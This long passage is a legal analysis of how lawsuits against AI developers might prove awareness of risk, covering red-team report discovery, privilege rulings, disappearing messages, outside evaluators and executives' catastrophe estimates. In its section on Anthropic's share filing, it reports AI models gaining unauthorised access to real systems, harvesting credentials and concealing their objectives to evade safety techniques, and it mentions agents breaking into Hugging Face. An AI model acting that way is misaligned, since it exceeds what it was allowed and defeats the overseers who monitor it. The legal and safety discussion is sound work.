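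One San Francisco court is now handling many of the private suits as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which lets a single judge manage related cases from different parts of California. They include a claim by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) call it a negligence claim, which would not require proof that OpenAI was aware of the risk. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits on 1 December. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

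## Internal red-team reports and messages obtained in discovery

A published system card rarely shows who read a bad result, when they read it, or why the company released the model anyway. The families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT will have to look for those details in test logs, drafts, emails and chat messages.

Suppose that in the water-plant example the red team finishes a report three weeks before the release. In the first draft, the testers write that the model gives strangers working instructions for taking over a pump controller. In the system card, the company writes only that refusals in this area could improve. The change suggests that somebody understood the danger well enough to want a milder description. It could also be innocent, for example if an engineer tried the instructions on real equipment and they failed. The plaintiffs would therefore want the comments on the draft as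 well as the draft itself.

The test logs might show that the company tested five versions of the model and published only the best score. Many document systems record who opened a file. A record that the head of the launch team opened the report on the morning of the decision would be better proof of awareness than the report alone. Minutes of the launch meeting might record the reasons for the release, which bear on whether the risk was justified. A new filter that blocked the instructions in a second test would be a much better reason than a rival's launch the following Tuesday.

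Dissent is less conclusive than it looks. If an engineer urged the head of the launch team in writing not to release the model, the message proves that she was warned. But someone in a large company probably objects to most launches, and a jury may see her as careful if she answered the engineer's points one by one.

### Requesting the report

In federal court, a party can demand any document relevant to a claim or defence, unless it is privileged or the burden of producing it is out of proportion to the case. The company then searches the files of particular employees, called custodians, so the choice of custodians largely determines which documents are found.

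Two of Elon Musk's companies, X and xAI, have fought over whose files must be searched in a lawsuit alleging that Apple and OpenAI shut out competitors by building ChatGPT into the iPhone. In his *Order* (2026) of 13 May, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas required Apple to search the files of its software chief, Craig Federighi, because he was likely a key decision-maker. Ray refused the same request for Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, because X and xAI had not explained what unique evidence Cook was likely to have. Plaintiffs who want messages from a developer's chief executive would do better with a specific allegation, like the claim in *Raine* that Sam Altman overruled safety staff.

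X and xAI also asked for Apple's internal documents about its employees' use of chatbots, arguing that Apple had promoted ChatGPT as safe while restricting its own staff's use of it. Ray ordered Apple to produce the policies but not every document about them, reasoning that a company can consider a product the safest available and still limit its use. Plaintiffs in an injury suit would get such documents more easily, because safety would be the central issue. But the defence could use Ray's reasoning to argue to the jury that internal restrictions do not prove a company's public statements false.

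In an earlier 22 January *Order* (2026), Ray refused to make OpenAI hand over its source code. He found the code irrelevant to the antitrust claims and added that a party seeking such sensitive material must first try to get the information another way. A report on attacking water plants is sensitive for a different reason, because it may contain working instructions. The developer could cite Ray's reasoning and offer a summary instead. The plaintiffs could fairly reply that a summary written for the lawsuit cannot show what the head of the launch team read before the release.

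### Running red teams through lawyers

The developer may also answer that the report is privileged. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. A separate rule protects work product, which is material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. Opponents can sometimes obtain the factual parts of work product if they have a substantial need for them and no reasonable alternative. A company that withholds documents normally has to list them with their dates, authors and recipients. Even if the report stays secret, the plaintiffs may learn from that list that the head of the launch team received it three weeks before the release.

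In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke warn that red teaming creates records that an opponent could use to show that a company knew of a flaw. To prepare for a dispute over privilege, they recommend setting up two separate tracks before testing starts. On one, the company tests its model's performance in the ordinary way. On the other, outside lawyers hire a different vendor to look for legal liability, under a contract that states this purpose. They advise showing the legal findings only to employees who need them to deal with legal risks, and disclosing as little as possible to anyone else. They wrote while President Biden's order on AI was in force, when no court had ruled on whether privilege covers AI red teaming. They thought it probably would if lawyers directed the work in order to give legal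 advice.

That is plausible for a test of whether a hiring model discriminates, because a lawyer has to compare the results with anti-discrimination law. It is much less plausible for the water-plant test. Most courts look at the primary purpose of a communication, and the main reason to test whether a model helps attackers is to decide what to fix and whether to release it. The report does little for safety unless the engineers who would fix the model read it, but each additional reader makes it look more like ordinary engineering work.

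Eichen and colleagues warn that disclosing even a summary of privileged testing can waive privilege over the findings behind it, particularly if a company releases the favourable parts and withholds the rest. A developer would take that risk by putting a privileged red team's best results in its system card.

Privilege also does not protect the underlying facts, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The plaintiffs' lawyer could ask the head of the launch team under oath whether she knew, on the day of the release, that the model had refused only 70 of 100 requests. She would have to answer even if she had learned it from a privileged report. But if she said she could not remember, the lawyer could not use the report to challenge her.

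### Reports that a company would have written anyway

The closest precedent for an outside red team's report comes from a data breach at Capital One. The bank had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate and report on any security incident. After discovering the breach in July 2019, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. All three then signed a new agreement for the same services on the same payment terms, except that Debevoise would direct Mandiant's work and receive its report. Debevoise received the report first, and copies later went to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

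Customers who sued over the breach asked for the report, and Capital One claimed that it was work product. A magistrate judge ordered the bank to produce it, and a district judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia agreed in a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* of June 2020. Capital One had to show that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report, which nobody disputed. It also had to show that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation. The bank could not show the second, because it had arranged before any breach to receive the same information, and it had paid Mandiant's retainer from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The report's wide circulation confirmed that the bank wanted it for business and regulatory reasons.

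Capital One objected that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping an investigator on call. The judge replied that companies could protect a legal investigation by using a different vendor, team or scope of work. After its own breach, the retailer Target had run separate investigations for business purposes and for its lawyers, and a court protected the lawyers' investigation.

A developer would usually have a weaker claim to work-product protection for its pre-release reports than Capital One had, because a lawsuit over a model is normally only a possibility before release. If the developer's safety framework promises tests for dangerous capabilities before each release, it also can't easily argue that it would not have run them without the prospect of litigation. A new investigation commissioned by its lawyers after an attack to prepare the defence would have a much better claim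 to protection. The *Capital One* ruling concerned only work product, so a developer could still claim attorney-client privilege for an earlier report if the report's purpose was legal advice.

English courts reached a similar position in *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979), in which a widow sought the railway's internal report on the collision that killed her husband. The report was marked as being for the Board's solicitor, but the railway had also prepared it to learn how to prevent further accidents. The House of Lords ordered disclosure because litigation was not the report's dominant purpose.

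A developer might argue instead that courts should protect honest self-criticism, since companies will test less if their findings become evidence against them. Some American trial judges have accepted a privilege of this kind since 1970, when one in Washington, D.C., protected the minutes of a hospital's meetings about quality of care. The privilege has little support in the courts where a developer is most likely to need it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to protect a cruise line's safety meetings held before an accident. It reasoned that companies have other strong incentives to review their safety and would rarely stop because of discovery. California's state courts cannot create the privilege, because the state's Evidence Code leaves new privileges to legislation.

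### Private review, production and trial

If the parties still disagree, a federal judge can read the disputed report privately before ruling. In California's state courts, which are handling many of the chatbot suits, a judge generally cannot read the report when a company claims attorney-client privilege. The California Supreme Court held in *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009) that the judge must decide from other evidence, such as why the company consulted the lawyer. A developer with a doubtful privilege claim may therefore find it easier to withhold a report in state court than in federal court.

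Suppose the townspeople are in federal court and the judge concludes that the water-plant report is ordinary testing. She might let the developer black out a page of legal advice and require it to produce the rest under a protective order, which limits who may read a document and what they may do with it. Capital One had to produce its report on such terms. A protective order makes it easier for a judge to require disclosure of dangerous or commercially sensitive material, but people harmed by the same model elsewhere may not learn of the report for years.

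The plaintiffs also have to get the report admitted at trial. They must show that it is genuine, which is rarely difficult when it came from the developer's own files. In federal court, a report written by the company's own employees is unlikely to be excluded as hearsay. If an outside firm wrote it, the plaintiffs must normally show that the firm was acting for the developer or that the developer adopted its findings. Otherwise they may be able to use it only to prove that the developer was warned. A judge can also exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The table of refusals would probably be admitted under that test, but a tester's joke that the whole team was going to prison might be excluded.

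Plaintiffs in tobacco, car and social media trials have used internal documents to prove companies' awareness of risk, but it is not clear that any plaintiff has yet used an internal safety evaluation this way in a trial against an AI developer. The San Francisco suits against OpenAI could be an example if they reach a jury.

### The OpenAI waiver rulings

A company can also lose privilege by how it defends itself. This almost happened to OpenAI in New York, where authors have sued it for willful copyright infringement. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, an online library. The company turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, and used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. The authors want to know why it deleted them, because evidence that OpenAI feared liability would help prove that the infringement was willful.

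OpenAI's account of why it deleted the datasets changed several times. In March 2024 its lawyers wrote that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025 Michael Trinh, a senior in-house lawyer, testified that the decision had involved legal counsel, and OpenAI's lawyers told him not to answer further questions about it. In June the company tried to replace the 2024 letter with a version that omitted the reason. By the end of July it was telling the authors that it did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

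Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang first ordered OpenAI, on 1 October 2025, to produce emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, about training and the deletion of Library Genesis material. She found that most of the documents OpenAI had withheld did not qualify as legal advice.

On 24 November she went much further, ruling that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications with in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* summarises her reasoning. She doubted that the reasons were ever privileged. Even if they were, OpenAI had disclosed one of them and then turned its privilege claims into a "moving target". She also held that OpenAI had put its good faith at issue by disputing willfulness, and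 that it could not do so while withholding communications that might undermine its case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her as saying that OpenAI could keep its privilege only if it gave up both its good-faith defence and any factual argument against willfulness.

On 6 February 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein set aside her ruling. In his *Opinion & Order* (2026), he held that OpenAI had waived nothing by mentioning non-use, because the statement revealed no legal advice. He called OpenAI's later wording "inartful" and its instruction to Trinh to withhold non-privileged facts improper, but found that its position on legal advice had been consistent.

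Stein distinguished between denying willfulness, which the authors have to prove, and asserting a good-faith belief that the copying was legal. Under copyright law, a finding of willfulness can raise damages to $150,000 per work, while a successful good-faith defence can reduce them to $200. In the same case, the plaintiff may fail to prove willfulness and the defendant may fail to prove innocence. OpenAI had told the court that it would not present a defence based on its state of mind, so it could dispute the authors' evidence of willfulness and keep its privilege. It would risk that privilege if it offered testimony that its employees had believed their conduct was lawful.

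By the same reasoning, a developer could deny that it was reckless without disclosing its lawyers' files, because the plaintiff has to prove awareness. The question is harder if the developer argues, as *Farmer* allows, that its staff honestly believed the risk was insubstantial. That is a claim about state of mind, but the belief concerns danger rather than legality and may not be based on legal advice. The head of the launch team could testify that she trusted the filter because the engineers had retested it. If she instead said she trusted it because the company's lawyers had approved the release, the plaintiff would have a strong argument for seeing what the lawyers wrote.

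If a red team working under privilege found that a new filter worked, the developer could not tell the jury so and still withhold the team's report. It would have to waive the privilege or defend itself without some of its best evidence.

OpenAI could give up testimony about its employees' beliefs because it had other defences, including fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. The same concession would do much more harm to a developer accused of recklessness, because if nobody testified to having thought the risk was small, the jury would have to judge the company's state of mind from its documents and the circumstances. Stein's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but California's Supreme Court took a broadly similar view in *Southern California Gas v. Public Utilities Commission* (1990), holding that a company does not waive privilege merely because its lawyers'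 advice would be relevant to the dispute.

The authors had also relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that a client uses to commit or conceal a crime or fraud. They had to show probable cause to believe that the communications themselves furthered a crime or fraud and that OpenAI intended them to facilitate or conceal it. Wang read a sample of the documents privately and rejected the argument, reasoning that any discussion of deleting the books must have come after the alleged crime of downloading them. Stein upheld that part of her decision.

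Plaintiffs alleging recklessness would have difficulty using the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege, because asking a lawyer whether to release a dangerous model is neither a crime nor a fraud. The exception might apply if a developer had its lawyers help draft a letter assuring a regulator that no red team had found a weakness, when the developer knew that one had.

### Disappearing messages

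Staff are often most candid in chat messages, which may be deleted before anyone asks for them. In a brief filed on 2 February 2026 in the iPhone case, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of systematically destroying evidence by using Signal and XChat, messaging services that can delete messages automatically. Its main witness was xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025 and now works for OpenAI. He stated under oath that xAI's senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, that Musk set their messages to disappear within a week, and that executives' messages disappeared sooner when the information was more sensitive. He also did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

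This witness had direct experience of the practice, but he works for xAI's opponent, and his account of why Musk preferred such messages is partly an inference. OpenAI had asked xAI to admit that executives and employees used disappearing messages for relevant matters. xAI denied the request on the basis that it was not currently aware of such communications. OpenAI replied that nobody could now find messages designed to delete themselves, and that xAI had not said whether its staff had used such tools in the past.

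At a hearing in May, X and xAI told Ray that they were still producing Musk's surviving XChat and text messages. He gave them until 3 June to finish and ordered them to search Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX as well, because a company controls the accounts that its executives use for its business. Later that month, OpenAI complained that it had received only 10 emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026).

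MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026) reports that X objected to Ray's order, arguing that Musk was not a plaintiff and should not be treated as identical to his companies. Mealey's *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails* (2026) reports that the district judge rejected X's objections, finding reason to believe that Musk had used his other companies' email for X or xAI business. Ray's order did not decide whether xAI had destroyed evidence, so that remains an allegation. X and xAI had resolved their claims against Apple by mid-September, but Katz's *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (2026) reported that their case against OpenAI was continuing.

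A company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant messages once it anticipates a lawsuit. If it fails and nobody can recover or replace the messages, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets the judge order measures to cure the harm to the other side. If the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge may tell jurors to presume that the messages were unfavourable, or decide the case against the company. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2020), which OpenAI cites, a federal court in California imposed the most severe kind of sanction after a chief executive introduced a disappearing-message app and told staff to use it.

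These rules might not help the townspeople much. If the launch team's messages disappeared a week after the release and the attack came six months later, the developer may not have anticipated any lawsuit when it lost them. The townspeople would then have to rely on whatever survived, such as a screenshot or an email that mentioned the discussion. If the messages disappeared after the attack, a jury might presume that they were unfavourable to the developer, but it would still have to consider whether they were likely to have been about water plants.

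Deliberate deletion can also be evidence of what a company was thinking, but it is often ambiguous. ChatGPT Is Eating the World points out that Judge Wang treated OpenAI's deletion of its pirated books as possible evidence of willfulness, whereas another judge had faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books permanently. A developer that deletes a collection of attack instructions after a test might be trying to hide what it found or just to keep the instructions from leaking.

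### Outside evaluators

Developers also use outside organisations to test their models. METR, for example, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. These groups may hold raw results, drafts and correspondence that the developer has lost or is withholding.

An American court could probably make such an organisation produce relevant records. A party to a federal lawsuit can subpoena a non-party under Rule 45, and a promise of confidentiality to the developer would not usually defeat the subpoena, though it might justify a protective order. The plaintiffs could also demand the records from the developer if its contract with the organisation gave it a right to obtain them. Apollo was founded in London, and the plaintiffs might need an English court's help to get records held in England. That court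 would generally order the production of specific documents only.

An evaluator would have better grounds than the developer for resisting discovery. Judges must protect outsiders from significant expense in answering a subpoena, so a small nonprofit could reasonably object to searching years of messages. It might also cite *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), in which the First Circuit refused to make two professors hand over confidential interviews with employees of Netscape, Microsoft's rival. The court was concerned that disclosure would discourage people from talking to researchers, and Microsoft could question Netscape's employees itself. The ruling would help an evaluator that had promised anonymity to a developer's staff, but it would help less with test results, especially if the developer no longer had its own copy.

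Hiring an evaluator through a law firm would not necessarily protect its report from discovery. If the evaluator already tested each new model under a standing contract, its report would closely resemble Mandiant's. Its records would have stronger protection if lawyers had hired it as a consultant to prepare for a particular lawsuit and did not plan to call it as a witness.

Even a damning record in an evaluator's files does not prove that the developer knew about a risk unless the evaluator shared the findings with the developer. The developer's comments on a draft of the evaluator's report would be especially useful, because they would show that someone at the company had read the findings and what that person wanted to change.

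## Executives' public estimates of catastrophe

Plaintiffs can find what chief executives have said on stage, in essays and in share offerings without a subpoena. To prove recklessness, they have to connect these statements, even those that sound like confessions, to the release that hurt them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, but he was talking about the whole future of AI. A company that gave its own product those odds would plainly be taking a substantial risk.

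### What they said

Amodei gave the figure on 17 September 2025 at a conference in Washington held by the news site Axios. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Jim VandeHei, a co-founder of the site, asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent and "really, really well" at 75 percent. He did not say how bad "really, really badly" was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives his range as 10 to 25 percent and treats it as the probability of humanity's destruction, though Amodei's answer did not specify that outcome. Two years before the conference, he had told Fortune (2023) that there was a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that AI would go wrong.

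Sam Altman's best-known remarks are older, and several appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which the fund and three other nonprofits filed against five developers in November 2026. The nonprofits quote Altman as saying in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". They cite a 2024 Stanford article, so at trial they would want a recording, partly so the jury could hear whether he was joking. A blog post from February 2015 is harder to dismiss. In it Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

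The nonprofits also say that Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he prepares for survival because AI might attack us. In that profile, AI was one of three dangers he listed, along with a lethal engineered virus, which he named first, and nuclear war. OpenAI's lawyers would show the jury the rest of the passage.

Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023. Axios reports that he has put the risk as high as 20 percent. In July 2025, after his company xAI released its Grok 4 model, he said that AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. This is his most damaging remark, even without a number, because it is about his willingness to accept the risk, which is closer to what lawyers mean by conscious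 disregard than an estimate of the risk's size is.

Other executives have been more guarded. Google's Sundar Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" in 2025 but said he was optimistic about avoiding disaster. The nonprofits quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on the need to keep control of superintelligence "so it serves rather than endangers us".

Several executives also signed a one-sentence statement that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It reads in part that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed, as did the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Musk and Zuckerberg did not. A signature proves that the signatory took the possibility of extinction seriously, but the statement gives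 no probability, date or cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues more generally that most extinction warnings are vague and that few trace the steps from present systems to a catastrophe.

Amodei's later writing is more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

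That essay appeared in September 2026. Suppose that agents running on an Anthropic model hijacked millions of computers in May 2027. The essay would be far better evidence of awareness than the 25 percent figure, because Amodei had described the kind of harm, how it might happen and roughly when. He had also acknowledged that Anthropic's models had behaved in a similar way. The essay would be almost no help to the victims of a biological attack.

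### Anthropic's share registration

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. About 93 pages of the filing describe "risk factors", or things that could lose investors money. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing.

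A registration statement differs from an interview in ways that matter to a court. One person answers in an interview without much preparation, whereas the company itself makes the disclosures in a registration statement, lawyers check them, and the chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors sign. Federal rules require the company to discuss the material factors that make its shares risky. Once the registration takes effect, investors can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act over a false statement or a misleading omission, and the company can be liable even if the mistake was innocent. Anthropic's October filing was preliminary, so that liability had not yet begun, but the filing was already the company's own statement.

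The same rules give lawyers a reason to include every danger they can think of, because an investor who has read a warning will find it harder to claim later that the company hid the risk. Anthropic could therefore say that a sentence about human extinction was included to prevent lawsuits and does not reflect anyone's considered estimate.

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as warning that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan adds that, according to Anthropic, this concern exists even "within our organization". From this wording, a defence lawyer could argue that the company was reporting a worry that some people hold. That would weaken the case for awareness less than it might seem, because the directors who signed had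 at least learned that their own staff were worried.

Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic had said too much or too little. Mills considered its risk factors the wildest in history. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company had mentioned existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and had played down the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic said little about the risks to anyone but investors. Chakravorti's objection would help Anthropic a little, because a company can be aware that an accident would ruin its share price without having thought carefully about the people the accident would hurt. Still, it is hard to imagine directors reading about existential risk and thinking only of the shares.

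The passages most useful to a plaintiff are less dramatic than estimates of catastrophe. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

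These are statements about Anthropic's own products, and the account of the four models describes something that had already happened. Courts are less tolerant of companies that describe past events as mere possibilities. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to pursue a claim that Google's parent company had misled them by warning of security failures in general terms after Google had discovered one.

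Anthropic was more specific a week later, in an amended version dated 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added language about its safety framework, stating that on its internal estimates it "may imminently meet" the framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This proves that Anthropic was comparing its forecasts with a threshold it had set for itself, although it doesn't describe an injury to anybody. Plaintiffs would ask for those estimates in discovery.

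### What the words prove

A chief executive's remarks about AI are normally admissible against the company as a party's own statement. But a news article offered to prove that Amodei made a remark is hearsay, because the article is the reporter's out-of-court statement. Plaintiffs would need the recording, or they could ask Amodei under oath whether he said it.

The date of a remark also affects its value as evidence. Altman made his 2015 remarks before OpenAI existed, so he was not speaking for it. Musk was already running SpaceX in 2014, but it was then a rocket company, and his opinion of AI had nothing to do with his job there. Plaintiffs could still offer either man's remarks to prove what he believed, but a belief from 2015 is weak evidence of what he knew about a model released in 2026. Altman's signature on the 2023 statement is better evidence because he was running OpenAI when he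 signed.

Once these statements are in evidence, an executive who has discussed catastrophe in public can hardly tell a jury that it never occurred to him. Amodei would also find it hard to claim that he thought the danger from AI as a whole was trivial. He has sometimes gone further, telling an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI models are "very unpredictable" and that controlling them is "very difficult".

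Executives may exaggerate risks for publicity, and a warning that was only marketing proves nothing about what the speaker believed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, warned about the danger of extinction in September 2026, many people took the post for a blunder or a "calculated dose of fear marketing". But few companies would want to tell a jury that their chief executive made up a risk of catastrophe to sell a product, especially if the company had repeated the risk to the securities regulator.

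Even so, Amodei could have meant every word of the 25 percent and also thought that Anthropic's next release was perfectly safe.

### From 25 percent to one release

The distance between the two beliefs is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that 25 percent is the chance of a catastrophe from AI. Suppose also that, if one happens, there is a 40 percent chance that loss of control caused it. If loss of control was the cause, there is a 20 percent chance that this company's models were responsible, and if they were, a 5 percent chance that it was this release and not some other. The chance that this release causes a catastrophe through loss of control is then:

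25% × 40% × 20% × 5% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000

Only the 25 percent figure comes from Amodei, and using it here assumes that "really, really badly" means catastrophe. The other three figures are invented. The table shows what happens if each side invents figures that suit it.

| Invented step | Defence | Example | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe (Amodei's figure) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
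| Loss of control is the cause | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| This company's models are responsible | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| This release is responsible | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Result | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67 |

None of these figures is absurd, yet the plaintiffs' result is 600 times the defence's. The executive's number is the only one with a source, but it does not narrow the range.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is a "substantial" risk depends on how a court weighs probability against harm. *People v. Hall*, the skiing case, supports treating a small chance as substantial when the harm is grave enough, and no harm is graver than everyone's death. If the catastrophe were extinction, a 1 in 1,000 chance would mean about eight million deaths on average, and each person alive would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by a single product release. That plainly exceeds the limit suggested by Britain's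 Health and Safety Executive, which is that a hazardous industry should expose a member of the public to a risk of death of at most 1 in 10,000 a year.

A defendant would answer that this reasoning sets no minimum probability. At one chance in a billion the average is still eight deaths, so almost anything that anyone could link to extinction would count as a substantial risk. A court might reasonably require some minimum, or at least some evidence that the danger is more than an arithmetical possibility. The example in *Hall* was a chance of one in six, ten times higher than even the plaintiffs' result in the table. In a California claim for punitive damages, the plaintiffs would have to show that the dangerous consequences were probable, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 does not meet that standard.

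Another weakness of the calculation is that it concerns extinction, while a real lawsuit will concern a smaller harm, such as hackers shutting down a hospital. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the company was aware of a substantial risk of that sort of harm, and the chance of a hospital attack may be much higher than 1 in 1,000. A jury can learn very little about that risk from an estimate of the chance of extinction, and a lot more from test results and earlier incidents.

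A plaintiff who still wanted to use the calculation would need evidence for the middle figures, because a lawyer can't make them up. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a California prosecutor tried to identify two robbers by multiplying his own guesses about how common their features were, including a partly yellow car and a woman's blond ponytail. He told the jury that the odds of another couple matching were 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, partly because no evidence supported the guesses.

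The executive would be the best source for the figures. Amodei could be required to say under oath how much of his 25 percent came from loss of control, and how much of that came from Anthropic. He would probably reply that he had never divided it up. He might also reject the approach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against imagining AI as a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on how carefully each developer behaves. On that view, a careful company's share of the danger could be far smaller than its market share.

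Internal documents are another possible source, since a company that forecasts its own risks may already have written down one or more of these numbers. Expert witnesses could also offer estimates if a judge finds their methods reliable enough, but reliability would be hard to show for an event that has never happened. An expert's figure also proves only how large the risk was, not that anyone at the company was aware of it.

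### The reasons for carrying on

Amodei has explained at length why he keeps building a technology that he thinks has a one in four chance of leading to disaster, and his reasons bear on whether the risk was justified. The *Model Penal Code* requires a jury to consider "the nature and purpose" of the defendant's conduct, so a sincere reason matters, but it isn't decisive because the jury judges for itself whether the reason was good enough.

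Amodei gives the benefits of AI as one of his reasons. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which illustrates how delay can lead to deaths. But if a developer counts only one release's share of AI's total risk, it must also count only that release's share of the total benefit, not every disease that AI will ever cure.

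Amodei also argues that if responsible companies stopped, authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. This argument has force when it is true of the release in question. If a careless rival was about to offer an equally capable model, holding this one back would have protected few people. But every developer can say the same about the others, and if juries always accepted it, no developer could ever be found reckless. Chinese competition also does not explain why one San Francisco company released a model with a weak filter a week before another released its own.

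Amodei concedes part of the objection. He thinks Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, most effectively when it leads the field, but he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Some critics doubt that Anthropic is unusually careful. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays allegations that the company quietly weakened its safety policy, including by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses, and that its real motives are commercial and strategic. Plaintiffs could check the alleged policy changes themselves by comparing successive versions of the policy.

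His third reason is that he believes AI can be built safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he writes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. It is still probably the most valuable of the three reasons as a defence, because an honest belief that the company's own models posed little danger would counter the claim that it was aware of the risk, as well as help justify its conduct. Plaintiffs would test that belief against the share registration, in which Anthropic admits that model capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. They would also ask what evidence would have made the company stop, and whether anyone had written that down.

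The September essay may cause Anthropic more trouble than the 25 percent estimate. Amodei wrote there that building AI "too fast is reckless" and that "we must slow the pace". He was using "reckless" in its everyday sense, and a witness's opinion on a legal question does not bind a court. But a plaintiff could fairly ask what Anthropic did next. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the company did not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Amodei announced voluntary first steps in the November essay. If a model released between the two essays were involved in a serious accident, Anthropic would find the release awkward to defend, because its chief executive had already said publicly that the industry was moving too fast.

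Amodei maintains that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. There is some evidence that a single company can pause for a while. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this autumn that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A pause by one developer is much easier than a worldwide halt, but a plaintiff who complains about one release needs to show only that the company could have waited.

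Unlike a surgeon's patient, most of the people a powerful AI system could kill have not agreed to the risk. A lower chance of catastrophe does not fully answer that objection, and none of Amodei's three reasons addresses it. Musk's wish to be alive to see what happens does not come close to justifying the risk.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

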